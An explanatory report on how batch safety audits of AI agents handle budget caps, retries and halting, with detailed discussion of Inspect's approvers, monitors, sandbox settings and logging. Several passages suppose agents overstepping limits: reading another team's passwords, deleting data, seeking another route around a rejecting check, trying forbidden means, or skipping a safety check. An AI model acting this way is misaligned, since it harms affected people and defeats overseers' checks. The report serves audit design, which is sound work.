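# Budget caps, retries and halting on harm in batch safety audits of AI agents

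## What a supervised batch audit consists of

In a batch safety audit, a program puts an AI agent through hundreds or thousands of prepared scenarios and counts how often the agent does something harmful. Nobody watches each attempt as it happens, so the program itself limits the audit's spending, reruns attempts that failed for technical reasons, and stops an attempt when an automated check reports harm. These controls protect the auditor's budget and other people's computers, but they also determine how much of the agent's behaviour the auditor sees, which can make the results hard to interpret.

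### Agents, harnesses, sandboxes and scenarios

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when a surrounding program gives it a task and lets it use tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model's reply specifies a tool and what to do with it, the program carries that out and sends back the result, and the model replies again. A *step* is one model call and the tool actions it leads to. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one scenario, and it may take dozens of steps.

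The *harness* is the program that loads the test scenarios, runs the agent through them, keeps a transcript and scores the outcome. The *audited model* is the model whose behaviour the audit measures. This report uses a separate term for it because the harness often calls other models too, for instance to judge whether a step was harmful.

A *red-team scenario* is a situation an auditor writes to draw out bad behaviour. Some scenarios ask the agent to do something harmful. Others set a harmless task but include a temptation to misbehave. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space on a company server might come across a file of another team's passwords, which it doesn't need to open to do the task.

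Agents in such scenarios run real commands, so the harness runs them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that it can throw away afterwards, typically a container or a virtual machine. How well the sandbox isolates depends on settings that are easy to get wrong. According to *Sandboxing*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its test framework Inspect, the framework's own configuration for Docker, a common container system, cuts the container off from the network. An auditor who supplies a custom configuration replaces that one entirely, and Docker then allows outbound internet access by default. Even the strict setting doesn't restrict the code of custom tools, which runs in the harness's process, outside the container.

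### How a batch audit differs from a chat test and a batch endpoint

In a chat test, the tester sends a prompt and judges whether the reply is acceptable. Each item takes one call, and a bad reply does no damage by itself because nothing acts on the text. An agent run may finish in three steps or loop until something stops it, and a harmful action takes effect when the tool executes, before anyone has scored the run. An agent audit therefore needs a way to intervene during the run, which a chat test mostly doesn't need.

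"Batch" can also refer to the batch endpoints that model providers sell, which accept many requests together, answer them later, and cost less than immediate replies. These endpoints come without scenarios, tools or stopping rules. A batch audit can use one, and *inspect_ai*, the UK AI Security Institute's reference for Inspect's functions, includes a `batch` option for this. But batch endpoints suit agents poorly because each step needs the result of the step before, so a run of 40 steps could have to wait in the provider's queue 40 times.

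### A worked example

An example audit has 250 scenarios. The agent attempts each one 4 times, for a total of 1,000 runs, because the same model can act differently in the same situation. Each run may last up to 40 steps, so the batch contains at most 40,000 steps, and each step is checked after it happens. If nothing interrupts it, the agent does something truly harmful in 2% of the runs, or 20 of the 1,000. The auditor does not know this figure and runs the audit to find it.

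Harm is rare among runs and rarer still among the steps the check examines. If each harmful run contains a single harmful step, the check has to find 20 steps among as many as 40,000, or one in 2,000, so even if it rarely flags a harmless step, its wrong flags could far outnumber its right ones. It also matters how the 20 harmful runs are spread across scenarios. The same 2% could come from 20 different scenarios, which would suggest an agent that occasionally goes wrong almost anywhere, or from just 5 scenarios in which the agent misbehaved on all four attempts, which would suggest an agent with a few reliable weak spots.

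### Inspect

The documentation for Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, describes these controls in unusual detail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that the institute published Inspect in May 2024, that Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and that METR built its evaluation platform on it. This is AISI's account of its own product, but both adopters run agent evaluations professionally.

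The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide describes an Inspect evaluation as having three parts: a dataset of scenarios, a solver that attempts them (a single model call or a full agent), and a scorer that grades the result. In one of the guide's examples, a security puzzle known as a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to find a hidden string on a Linux machine. The agent gets a shell and Python inside a Docker sandbox and may submit up to three answers, and Inspect ends the conversation at 30 messages.

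Inspect calls a scenario a *sample*, each repeat an *epoch*, and a model call a *turn*. The worked example would be a dataset of 250 samples with 4 epochs and a limit of 40 turns.

### The supervisor's loop

The *supervisor* is the part of the harness around the model calls that decides whether to continue, retry or stop. Stripped down, it looks like this:

```
for each run in the batch:
    if earlier results make the run unnecessary: end as SKIPPED
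    repeat:
        if any cap is used up: end as CAPPED
        reply = call the audited model
        if the reply is a refusal: end as REFUSAL
        if the reply is a final answer: end as COMPLETED
        if the check flags the proposed action: end as HALTED
        result = execute the action in the sandbox
        flag = check the result
        record the step and the flag
        if there is a flag: end as HALTED
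on a technical failure at any point: end as ERROR
```

"End as" means the supervisor logs the ending, the reason and the last reply, then moves on to the next run. A *cap* is a limit on tokens, money, time or steps. The supervisor checks it before each model call, so that a run that has reached its cap does not make another call. After an error, the supervisor may also requeue the run for another try.

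The loop has two places for a check: before an action runs and after its result comes back. A check on the proposed action can prevent harm, but it is based on the command alone. In the disk-space scenario, the agent might list the contents of a folder, which looks harmless as a command, and get the passwords back in the output. A check on the result could reveal this, but too late to prevent that step. The worked example uses only the later check, so a halt there prevents the next harmful step but not the first.

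Inspect can check an action before it happens because every command passes through it. The UK AI Security Institute describes Inspect as running outside the sandbox and sending commands into it. An off-the-shelf agent such as Claude Code runs its own tool loop, so Inspect instead examines the tool calls in each model response before passing the response to the agent, according to the institute's *Tool Approval*.

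Inspect calls a check at this point an *approver*, and it has more options than the pseudocode shows. It can approve the call, modify its arguments, reject it, escalate it to another approver (such as a human) or terminate the run. Inspect also has a *review* stage for tool results and an experimental component called Sentinel for monitors that watch the agent's steps. The UK AI Security Institute notes that each of these is off by default, so an auditor who installs Inspect and launches 1,000 runs has no checks for harm without adding them.

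### How a run can end

The loop has six exits, and each supports a different conclusion about the agent.

| Ending | What happened | What it shows about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The agent finished or submitted an answer | Whether harm occurred in the whole run |
| Capped | The run used up its tokens, money, time or steps | Whether harm occurred before the cap |
| Error | A connection failed, a sandbox crashed, or similar | Whether harm occurred before the failure, if the transcript survives |
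| Refusal | The audited model or its provider's filter declined | That something blocked this request, though not always that the agent itself would have |
| Halted | A check flagged harm and the supervisor stopped the run | That the check fired at this step, rightly or wrongly |
| Skipped | The supervisor never started the run | Nothing directly |

A run that hits its budget cap or crashes partway without any harm is *censored*, meaning we know only that no harm had appeared by the time it stopped.

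Failing to separate runs by how they ended distorts the harm rate even in simple cases. Suppose that in the worked example 200 sandboxes crash before the agent acts, and 16 of the other 800 runs are harmful. The harm rate among runs that took place is 2%. If the harness records the crashes as "no harm found", the auditor divides 16 by 1,000 and reports 1.6%, so the crashes make the agent look safer.

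Inspect's defaults suit tests of ability but need care in a safety audit. When a run hits a cap, Inspect ends it without an error and still scores it, "nearly always as 'incorrect'", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*. That is reasonable for a puzzle, because the agent did fail to solve it within the budget. But a safety scorer checks whether the agent did harm. If a cap ends a run at step 22 and the agent has done no harm by then, the scorer will return "no", even though the result covers only the first 22 steps.

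By default, Inspect does not score a run that ended in an error, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors*. A content filter's refusal does not count as an error, so the run continues and the scorer grades whatever the agent produced. A provider's filter can therefore block the audited model at the point where it might have misbehaved, which makes the agent look well behaved. Auditors can set an option that makes such refusals fail the run, but the option responds only to the filter's stop signal. If the model itself declines in ordinary prose, the run would still look complete until a person or a scorer reads the output.

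Halts are the easiest to misclassify. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* lists separate log fields for errors and limits, and a termination by an approver goes in the limit field, as does an exhausted budget. The two can be distinguished by the stored reason, which for an approver's termination is "Tool call approver requested termination." An analyst who only counts runs with a limit will mix runs halted for harm with runs that exhausted their budgets. A person can also stop a run by hand, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Control Channel* describes three ways for Inspect to log this. It can be logged as an operator's limit with a score, which is the default, as an error, or as a cancellation without a score. Two auditors who stop the same run for the same reason could therefore get different harm rates if they choose different options.

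Runs that were planned but never carried out may be missing from the log. Inspect has an early-stopping feature that skips runs on the basis of earlier results, such as the fourth attempt at a scenario after three identical outcomes, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Early Stopping* documents that the log lists every run skipped this way. But if an operator winds a task down early, the runs still in the queue do not appear in the log, and the task can still be marked as completed. In the log format that the UK AI Security Institute describes, the gap is still visible in the summary figures, because the number of completed runs is smaller than the planned total. Inspect also records how many runs the log covers, in a field it leaves empty in ordinary logs.

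The log is often the only record of what happened in a run, so if the harness doesn't write down how the run ended, no analysis of the log can recover it. Patey, Allaire and colleagues (2026), a group from AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and other organisations, propose a procedure for analysing such logs, partly to establish whether an evaluation worked as intended. They note that the field still lacks a standard approach.

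### Measuring behaviour and preventing damage

The supervisor has to let the agent act, so that the audit measures what the agent does, but also has to stop it before it damages anything real. These two jobs usually don't conflict, but they do in the harmful runs, which are the ones the auditor cares about.

In the disk-space example, the agent opens the other team's password file at step 12, a check flags this, and the supervisor halts the run. If the sandbox had a forgotten route to a real network, the halt may have saved a real server. But the auditor now cannot tell what the agent would have done next. It might have closed the file and mentioned it in its final report, or it might have logged in to the other team's server and deleted their data to make room. The log would be identical in both cases. If the supervisor halts all 20 harmful runs in the worked example this way, the auditor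 learns that the agent took a first harmful action in 2% of runs, but not how often it would have gone on to a second. The second number may well matter more to somebody deciding whether to release the model.

Letting every run finish gives a better measurement than halting early, provided the sandbox holds. In a container with no network and invented passwords, the worst outcome is the loss of invented files, so halting early has little benefit. Inspect supports letting runs finish, since its Sentinel monitors can record flags without acting on them.

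A middle option is to block the flagged action and let the run continue. With Inspect's "reject" decision, the tool does not run, and the model receives a message explaining that its call was rejected and why. This prevents the damage from that one action, but the agent also learns that something is checking its actions. It may then behave better than it otherwise would, or look for another route. The rest of the run is therefore evidence of how the agent behaves under visible supervision.

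When to halt therefore depends heavily on the sandbox. The more confident an auditor can be that nothing will get out of it, the longer the supervisor can safely watch before halting.

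## Budget caps: what they count and when they take effect

An audit costs more the longer the supervisor lets runs continue, so auditors also cap the resources each run may use. The resource they count affects which runs end early, and the timing of the supervisor's checks affects how far a run can exceed its cap.

### What each unit counts

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. Inspect can cap a run in any of the units below.

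| Unit | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Everything the model reads and writes, over all calls | Price differences between kinds of token |
| Output tokens | What the model writes, including its reasoning | The cost of long inputs |
| Weighted tokens | A formula, such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output | Any price the formula gets wrong |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by prices the auditor enters | The cost of sandboxes and servers |
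| Steps | Calls to the model | The size of each call |
| Messages | Everything in the conversation, including tool results | The length of each message |
| Clock time | Time since the run began | Whether the run was working or queueing |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting | Some work that goes on during a wait |

Total tokens grow much faster than steps because each call normally sends the whole conversation again. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 40-step run ends with a conversation of 40,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 820,000. A cap of half that total would allow about 28 steps, not 20. A cap on output tokens avoids this effect, but it doesn't limit how much an agent reads from files.

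To cap spending in money, Inspect needs each model's prices for input, output, and writing to and reading from the provider's cache. It won't run without these prices but doesn't check whether they are right, so an auditor who enters half the true prices allows the audit to spend twice the intended amount. Providers sometimes pass a refused request to a fallback model, and Inspect then calculates the cost from that model's prices if it has them. The auditor should look for these cases anyway, because the reply didn't come from the audited model.

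One step can produce several messages if the agent calls several tools at once, so a 30-message cap allows such an agent fewer steps than an agent that calls one tool at a time. Inspect compares the message cap with the current length of the conversation, so an agent that keeps summarising its own history could stay under the cap for a long time.

Clock time is simple to measure but makes results depend on how busy the provider is. Working time is meant to correct for this. To calculate it, Inspect takes clock time and subtracts the time a run spends waiting for a connection or a free sandbox, retrying failed requests, or waiting for an approver's decision. But Inspect can't detect all the work that happens during a wait, such as a background process in the sandbox, so working time can come out too low. Inspect also checks the working-time cap only at certain points, such as when the agent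 calls the model, so a run with a hung command may never reach the next check.

A clock-time cap doesn't have this problem because it cancels whatever is in progress. The UK AI Security Institute therefore advises auditors always to back up a working-time cap with a clock-time cap. Its example is a 10-minute working-time cap with a 30-minute clock-time cap.

### Where a cap applies

A cap can cover a single call, a block of code, one agent, a run or a whole batch. For a single call, the auditor limits how many tokens the model may write in its reply. A cap on one agent is useful when a main agent delegates work to sub-agents.

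In Inspect, a token counts towards every token cap open at the time, so nested caps don't add up to a larger budget. A sub-agent with a cap of 200,000 tokens, inside a run with a cap of 500,000, gets less than its full allowance if the run has already used more than 300,000. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, each counter starts from zero when its block opens. A sub-agent that the main agent calls five times therefore gets a new allowance each time, and only the run's cap limits the total. For messages, however, Inspect checks only the innermost cap, so a loose inner cap can override a strict outer one.

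Inspect ends a run that reaches its own cap. But when a sub-agent used as a tool reaches its cap, the main agent receives a message about it and the run continues. If the run later finishes normally, an auditor who sorts runs only by how they ended would count it as completed, even though the sub-agent stopped early.

A per-run cap does not limit the total cost of the batch. With a cap of $2.00, the 1,000 runs in the worked example could cost $2,000, and every rerun adds to that. Inspect also excludes model calls by approvers, reviewers and its built-in monitors from the run's token and cost caps, so these calls add to the total too.

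An auditor can cap the batch by giving the audit its own account or key with a spending limit at the provider. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, points out that the auditor's own code can't bypass such a limit. But once the account reaches the limit, the provider would presumably reject every later call, and the remaining runs would end as errors rather than as capped runs.

The harness could instead keep its own total for the batch, as long as all its parts share one counter. Microsoft describes a case where they didn't in TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. Two agents worked on the same run in separate processes, and each process kept its own count against the run's $2 cap, so together they could spend $4 while every test passed. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into a ledger that both agents read and write. An audit that spreads its batch over several machines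 could easily have the same problem.

### How spending passes a cap

Before a call, the supervisor knows roughly how much text it is sending but not how much the model will write, so it learns the exact cost only afterwards. Suppose a run with a $2.00 cap has spent $1.99 and its next call could cost up to $0.15. There are three common ways to apply the cap:

- **Test after each call.** The supervisor sends the call, adds its cost to the total and then compares the total with the cap. The run can end at $2.14.
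- **Test before sending.** The supervisor compares $1.99 with $2.00, finds that some money is left and sends the call. The run can again end at $2.14, because the test covers only past spending.
- **Reserve the worst case.** The supervisor adds the possible $0.15 to the $1.99 and refuses the call, so the run ends at $1.99. If the call had fitted, the supervisor would have set $0.15 aside and released the unused part after the reply.

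The overshoot grows when a run makes calls in parallel, such as when an agent delegates work to eight sub-agents. If all eight check the cap before any call finishes, each finds $1.99 spent and goes ahead. Eight calls at up to $0.15 each can add $1.20, bringing the run to $3.19. If every run in the batch overshot by this much, the audit would cost about $3,200 instead of $2,000.

Reservation prevents this only if the supervisor checks the cap and reserves the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, all eight calls could pass the check before any had reserved money. Programmers usually use a lock, which lets only one call at a time check the cap and reserve money.

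According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), since version 0.3.277, released on 6 October 2026, Inspect refuses to send a call if the run has already reached its token or cost cap, including when usage exactly equals the cap. With a $2.00 cap, this prevents a pointless call once the run has spent $2.00, but a run at $1.99 can still send one more call, or eight at once.

Inspect's token and cost caps also rely on what UK AISI calls "cooperative" checking, meaning the code that spends the tokens or money has to trigger the check. Inspect's ordinary model calls do this, but a custom tool that contacts a provider directly would spend money outside the cap.

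Updates to Inspect can also change when a cap takes effect. UK AISI lists a 19 October fix for Inspect undercounting usage when one call led to several billed requests. Two days later, another fix made Inspect count model calls and commands as working time when they run while another part of the run waits. After these updates, the same cap could end the same run earlier, so auditors comparing two batches should check that both used the same version of Inspect.

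### Overruns in practice

Khan collected cases in which agent software spent more than its users intended. He started with popular open-source projects on GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs, and kept those that offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs. He then searched the reports of 21 projects for words such as "budget" and "infinite loop". He kept 110 of 167 candidates and counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents. The other 47 are mostly missing features that maintainers acknowledged or users requested.

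Khan sorts all 110 cases, not just the 63, by cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Prompts that kept growing | 13 |
| Growth in storage | 13 |
| No budget setting, or a broken one | 12 |
| Work delegated to several agents | 11 |
| Provider settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflated costs | 6 |

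A single user had the largest confirmed loss, about $2,150. In another case, a model that only observed an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in one call. This matters for auditors because Inspect doesn't count its monitors' usage toward the run's cap.

The catalogue shows that these failures recur, but not how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having had them. It also leaves out closed products and incidents that weren't publicly reported. The causes are less certain than the table suggests, because when a second person sorted the cases, agreement was only moderate (0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on whether a report described a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. But the figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping that can't be reproduced directly from the published labels.

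Khan also compared ways of enforcing a cap, using a task in which an agent keeps retrying. The table gives spending as a share of a $0.0054 cap, averaged over ten runs in most cells. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents, and LiteLLM is a program that passes requests to model providers.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, step limit | 118% | 881% | 606% |
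| CrewAI, step limit | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen, step limit | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph, cost test after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM, cost test after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's reservation system | 12% | 0% | 34% |

Step limits are a poor substitute for a spending cap because the cost of a step varies so much between models. With AutoGen limited to four turns, one model cost a third of the budget and another cost nine times the budget. Checking the cost after each call limited the overshoot to a single call, but the cap was so small that this still exceeded it by up to 68%.

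Reservation never exceeded the cap, partly because it let so little run. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst-case cost of the first call was already above the cap, so the agent never started. An auditor who set caps this tight would learn nothing about the agent.

The comparison is fairer with a larger cap of $0.02, where reservation allowed some calls. With Claude Sonnet 4, the other five methods overspent in all 30 of their runs, while reservation never did. Khan had turned off most of the randomness in the model's replies, so the 30 runs were nearly identical. A set of 160 runs with varying randomness is better evidence, and reservation never exceeded the cap in those either.

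Khan separately tested what happens when agents make calls in parallel. Three sub-agents shared a budget of $0.0006, and each made a call costing $0.00023. Without a lock, all three passed the budget check and together overspent in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, only one call went through. Khan's own system uses the programming language Rust to reject code that shares a budget unsafely, but for a single agent, a four-line Python counter did equally well with the same cost estimates. An audit harness therefore doesn't need special software for this, as long as its lock works correctly.

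Khan's default reservation method set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average. This hardly matters for a run that makes one call at a time. If each call costs $0.03, the supervisor reserves about $0.19 and later releases most of it, so the run stops with less than $0.19 left. With eight parallel calls, it would reserve about $1.50 of a $2.00 budget at once. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the reservation close to the true cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Over the 40,000 steps of the worked example, that adds up to 10 to 19 hours of waiting, divided among the runs that proceed in parallel.

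Even a careful reservation can fail if the numbers behind it are wrong. Some models reason at length before answering, and Khan warns that providers may bill for this hidden text beyond the limit set on the reply. Providers can also underreport usage. When Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true amount, two thirds of sessions went over the cap, and the average session ended 14% over. The supervisor can't detect this from its own records, so the auditor needs to compare them with the bill.

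### Whether agents can foresee running out

An agent that could tell when its budget was too small might stop early and save the rest. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well five models do this: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions by searching, fixed bugs in real software and managed a simulated warehouse.

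The researchers recorded each agent working without a budget constraint. They then replayed the recording up to each step and prompted the same model for either an estimated range of how much more it would need or a judgment that it could no longer succeed within the budget. Asking afterwards kept the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

All five models were too optimistic: on every task, they underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth. Models that were better at a task weren't much better at predicting how much budget it would take.

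The warnings could still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models wrongly answered "impossible" at 2.2% to 6.6% of the steps they judged in successful runs. Because one wrong answer would stop a run, a long run has many chances to stop by mistake.

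Stopping failing runs early is less attractive in a safety audit. Lin and colleagues treat the rest of a failing run as waste because the agent won't complete its task anyway. But an agent that can't complete its task by permitted means may try forbidden ones, and an auditor who stops the run early would miss this.

An auditor could also tell the agent how much budget it has left. This is easy in Inspect, which makes the remaining amount available to the code that runs the agent. But it might change the behaviour under audit. An agent with $0.10 left could skip a safety check to save money, or give up before it reached the temptation in the scenario. The *BAGEN* results don't show whether this happens, because the agents did their tasks without a budget constraint and were only asked about budget afterwards.

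Some agents are designed on the assumption that knowing the budget affects their choices. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) has a controller that decides what work to do next. One stage of the controller lists options without access to the remaining budget, so that valuable ideas are listed even if they would use much of it. Another stage then weighs each option against what is left. This design is not an experiment on the effect of budget information, but it gives an auditor a reason to be careful about revealing the budget to an agent.

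The safest choice is to match how people will use the agent, so the supervisor should show the audited agent its budget if the deployed agent will see one, and withhold it otherwise. The auditor needs to treat all runs in a batch the same way and record whether the agent saw its budget.

### Steering a run or stopping it

The supervisor can also act before the budget runs out. Microsoft's TokenOps first tries to *steer* a run by making its next call cheaper. At about 80% of the budget, it can switch to a cheaper model, shorten the prompt, or insert an instruction such as "answer from what you have". If the next call might still exceed the budget, TokenOps limits the length of the reply. It stops the run only as a last resort, because stopping a legitimate run defeats the purpose of having the agent.

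Microsoft reports that in 27 trials this reduced total spending from $1.84 with no cost control to $0.39, and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. These are the company's own figures for its own system. They don't show whether the answers were still correct, which Microsoft says its cost controls can't measure.

Steering is usually the wrong choice for an audit, though it makes sense for most products. If the supervisor switches to a cheaper model at step 30, the remaining steps are no longer evidence about the audited model. A shortened prompt may have lost the rule that the scenario tests, and an inserted instruction to finish quickly puts pressure on the agent that the scenario didn't include. A run that stops at its cap is censored, which causes problems for the harm rate, but everything up to that point is valid evidence.

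Steering work to a cheaper model is safer for parts of the harness that aren't under audit, such as the step that writes summaries for the auditor after a run has finished. Using a cheaper model as the check is riskier, because it could miss more harm or raise more false alarms.

If an audit covers an agent with its own cost controls, those controls are part of the system being tested and should stay on. The results then describe the agent together with its controls and may not apply to the model alone.

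### Memory and processor limits

Sandboxes also limit memory and processor use. These limits can end a run or slow it down until it reaches a budget cap, though they aren't budget caps in the usual sense.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, warns that agents' scores can vary drastically with sandbox resources and other settings. Faults in the test infrastructure can also cause large swings between single trials. To reduce this noise, the Laguna team averaged four runs of each test. They also repaired some test environments, for instance where an outside service limited how often the scoring program could download files. Averaging helps with random faults, but it can't correct for a memory limit that is too low in every run.

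Agents that share a machine may also get less done before they reach a clock-time cap. The *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which eight coding agents running at the same time took 1.22 times as long when they shared 128 processor cores as when each had 16 to itself. At that rate, a 15-minute cap allows only as much work as about 12 minutes would without sharing. Sharing wouldn't change how much work a step cap allows, so an auditor who sees many runs reach the clock-time cap but few reach the step cap should suspect slow machines before suspecting the agent.

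If a run exceeds its memory limit, the auditor has to decide whether the agent or the infrastructure was responsible. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can make programs run faster, has a written rule that excludes runs cut short by an outside service or an infrastructure fault. If the agent itself used up the memory, the benchmark keeps the run and scores whatever the agent left behind. Its tasks allow between 4 and 32 gibibytes of memory and up to eight hours per run.

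The same rule would suit a safety audit, because exhausting a machine's memory might matter on a real server. But the rule works only if the memory limit is realistic. If the limit is too low, ordinary actions would crash the sandbox, and the auditor would blame the agent for crashes caused by the settings.

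## Retries: which failures may be run again

When a sandbox crashes or a connection drops, the supervisor can record an error or try again. Trying again saves work that the fault would otherwise waste. But an agent may act differently on the second attempt, so if harmful attempts fail more often than harmless ones, retries replace some of them with harmless attempts.

### Four kinds of retry

"Retry" can mean four different operations:

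| Operation | What the supervisor repeats | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Resend | One model call | The conversation and the sandbox, unchanged |
| Rerun | A whole run, from the first step | Only the record of the error |
| Resume | A run, from its last checkpoint | The conversation, chosen files and usage counts, but no running programs |
| Batch rerun | The runs that have no result yet | All finished runs and their scores |

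**Resends** happen within a step, before the agent has received a reply, so nothing in the run has changed. According to UK AISI's *Options*, Inspect by default resends failed requests as often as necessary and sets no time limit on a call. Runs would therefore wait during a provider outage rather than fail.

An auditor can set a timeout, after which Inspect abandons the call and sends it again. This may bias the replies slightly, because long replies are more likely to time out and be replaced by new ones. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* suggests choosing an acceptable rate of needless timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout to match. At that rate, the 40,000 calls in the worked example would include about 40 needless resends. Inspect can also time out only when a streamed reply stops arriving, so that long replies still in progress aren't cut off.

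A rerun starts with a new sandbox and an empty conversation. Inspect reruns failed runs only if the auditor asks for it. By default, it fails the whole evaluation at the first error, so an auditor with 1,000 runs will usually want to tolerate some errors, for instance in up to 10% of runs.

Resuming a run depends on checkpoints, which are saved copies of its state. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* lists what Inspect saves: the agent's conversation, the sandbox user's home directory (or other directories the auditor chooses), the run's history, and its token, cost and time counts. Inspect does not save running programs, open connections or anything outside the sandbox. If the agent had started a web server before the checkpoint, the server would be gone after a resume, although the conversation would still show the agent starting it.

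By default, Inspect saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens. A 40-step run whose conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per step would reach its first checkpoint only after step 32, so a crash at step 30 would send the agent back to the beginning. Auditors can set a shorter interval, such as every three steps. They should also check which version of Inspect they have, because UK AISI lists a fix on 31 October 2026 that makes reruns after an error resume from the latest checkpoint.

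Some runs can't resume after a crash because Inspect refuses to restore certain special files, including programs that run with another user's privileges. An agent that tries to gain extra privileges might well create such a file, so the runs the auditor cares about could be harder to recover.

**Batch reruns** pick up an interrupted batch. Inspect keeps the finished runs, repeats the others and writes a new log next to the old one. If the harness crashed, Inspect can also recover finished runs that it hadn't yet written to the log, but only for three days. The UK AI Security Institute warns auditors to retry only logs they trust, because a retry runs code that the log names. A batch rerun can happen days after the first attempt, so the auditor should check that the model and settings haven't changed.

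### Waiting between attempts

Retrying immediately can make an overloaded service worse. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its book on running large services, describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which come back a second later on top of the next 10,100. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200. Rejections keep rising by 100 each second, and the server may eventually crash.

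The usual remedy is *exponential backoff*, which means waiting longer after each failure, for instance 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8, up to some maximum. But if 100 runs lose their connection at the same moment and all wait exactly 1 second, they all retry at once. Programmers therefore add *jitter*, a random change to each wait that spreads the retries out.

Waiting alone doesn't limit the number of retries, so large services also set a *retry budget*. Google's *Handling Overload* describes two limits. Each request gets at most three attempts, and each client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. With only the first limit, retries would raise a badly overloaded service's traffic to almost three times its normal level, but adding the second keeps it to about 1.1 times.

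Amazon has a similar method. Each retry uses a token from a limited supply, and once the tokens run out, retries continue only at a fixed rate. Amazon is wary of *circuit breakers*, which stop all calls when errors pass a threshold, because they are hard to test and can delay recovery.

Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that backoff helps with short spikes of overload, but helps in the long term only if it reduces the total work. The total work in a batch audit is fixed, so backoff can help during a brief overload, but calls will keep failing if the auditor has launched more parallel runs than the provider's rate limit allows. The auditor then needs to lower the number of parallel connections, which Inspect allows when retrying a batch.

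There is no point in retrying a malformed request unchanged, or one whose conversation is too long for the model, because it will fail every time. When a conversation is too long, one of Inspect's built-in agents shortens it and tries again. Until a fix on 9 October 2026, the agent could resend the same request indefinitely if the shortened conversation was still too long.

### How layers of retries multiply

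When several layers of a harness retry, their attempts multiply. Suppose the provider's client library tries each call up to three times, Inspect calls the library up to three times, and the supervisor tries the whole run up to three times. If the provider is down, a single step can lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. Google gives an example with four attempts at each of three layers, which makes 64 calls, and Amazon gives one with three attempts at each of five layers, which makes 243.

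Both companies recommend retrying at only one layer. Google chooses the layer directly above the failure, and Amazon notes that retrying from the top can waste work that has already succeeded. In an audit, a lost connection therefore calls for resending the model call, since a rerun would discard up to 39 finished steps. A crashed sandbox needs a rerun or a resume, because resending a model call can't repair it.

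Inspect resends requests without limit by default, so a lost connection never triggers a rerun. Retries start to multiply when an auditor limits resends and also allows reruns. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect's live display counts resends, reruns and attempts at the whole task separately, so an auditor can see where retries are happening.

### Why rerunning errors biases the harm rate

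Suppose 10% of attempts are harmful. Harmful attempts crash the sandbox half the time, perhaps because they delete files that it needs, and other attempts crash 5% of the time. In 1,000 first attempts, this gives:

| | Attempts | Crashed | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 905 |

Of the 905 attempts that finished, 50 (5.5%) are harmful. The supervisor reruns the 95 that crashed, and because the odds haven't changed, 5.5% of the reruns that finish are harmful too. Once every run has finished, the log contains 1,000 results and shows a harm rate of 5.5%, although the true rate is 10%. Leaving out the crashed attempts would also give 5.5%, but the auditor would see that 95 results were missing.

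More generally, if *h* is the true harm rate, *a* the share of harmful attempts that crash and *b* the share of harmless attempts that crash, the rate after retries is:

h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)(1 − b)]

The reported rate is unbiased if *a* equals *b*. It is too high if harmless attempts crash more often, for instance because they last longer.

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of harm. If the agent always misbehaves in a certain scenario, a rerun will be harmful again, so retries can't hide it. In the worked example, the true rate of harm is 2%. If crashed runs were retried until they finished, with the same crash rates, the reported rate would fall to about 1.1% when the harm is spread evenly over all runs. It would stay at 2% if all the harm came from five scenarios in which the agent misbehaves every time. Unlimited retries therefore mainly hide occasional misbehaviour,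 which is also the hardest kind to find by other means.

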